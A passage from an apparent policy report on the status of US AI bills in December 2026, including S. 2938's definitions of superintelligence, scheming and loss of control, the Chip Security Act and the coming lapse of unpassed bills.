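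The work of 2025 may have mattered most for the terms it gave Congress. S. 2938, a Senate bill, defined superintelligence, scheming and loss of control a year before most members had reason to look for such definitions. In September 2026, its sponsors could argue that recent incidents were the kind the bill had described. But they would have been much less likely to persuade anyone to listen without the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the AI companies.

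### Where the bills stand in December 2026

There is no sign that Congress has enacted S. 2938, S. 1792, the shutdown bill or the ban on superintelligence, or that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune have reached an agreement since the election. Of the unfinished bills, the Chip Security Act has the best chance of becoming law because members can attach it to the fiscal year 2027 defense act.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can introduce them again, as Andrea Salinas did with the bill on synthetic DNA, but committees will have to start over. Before the election, Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. They won, and will decide in the new year whether to create one. The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress by January 31, and the law requires the department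 to publish the unclassified part.
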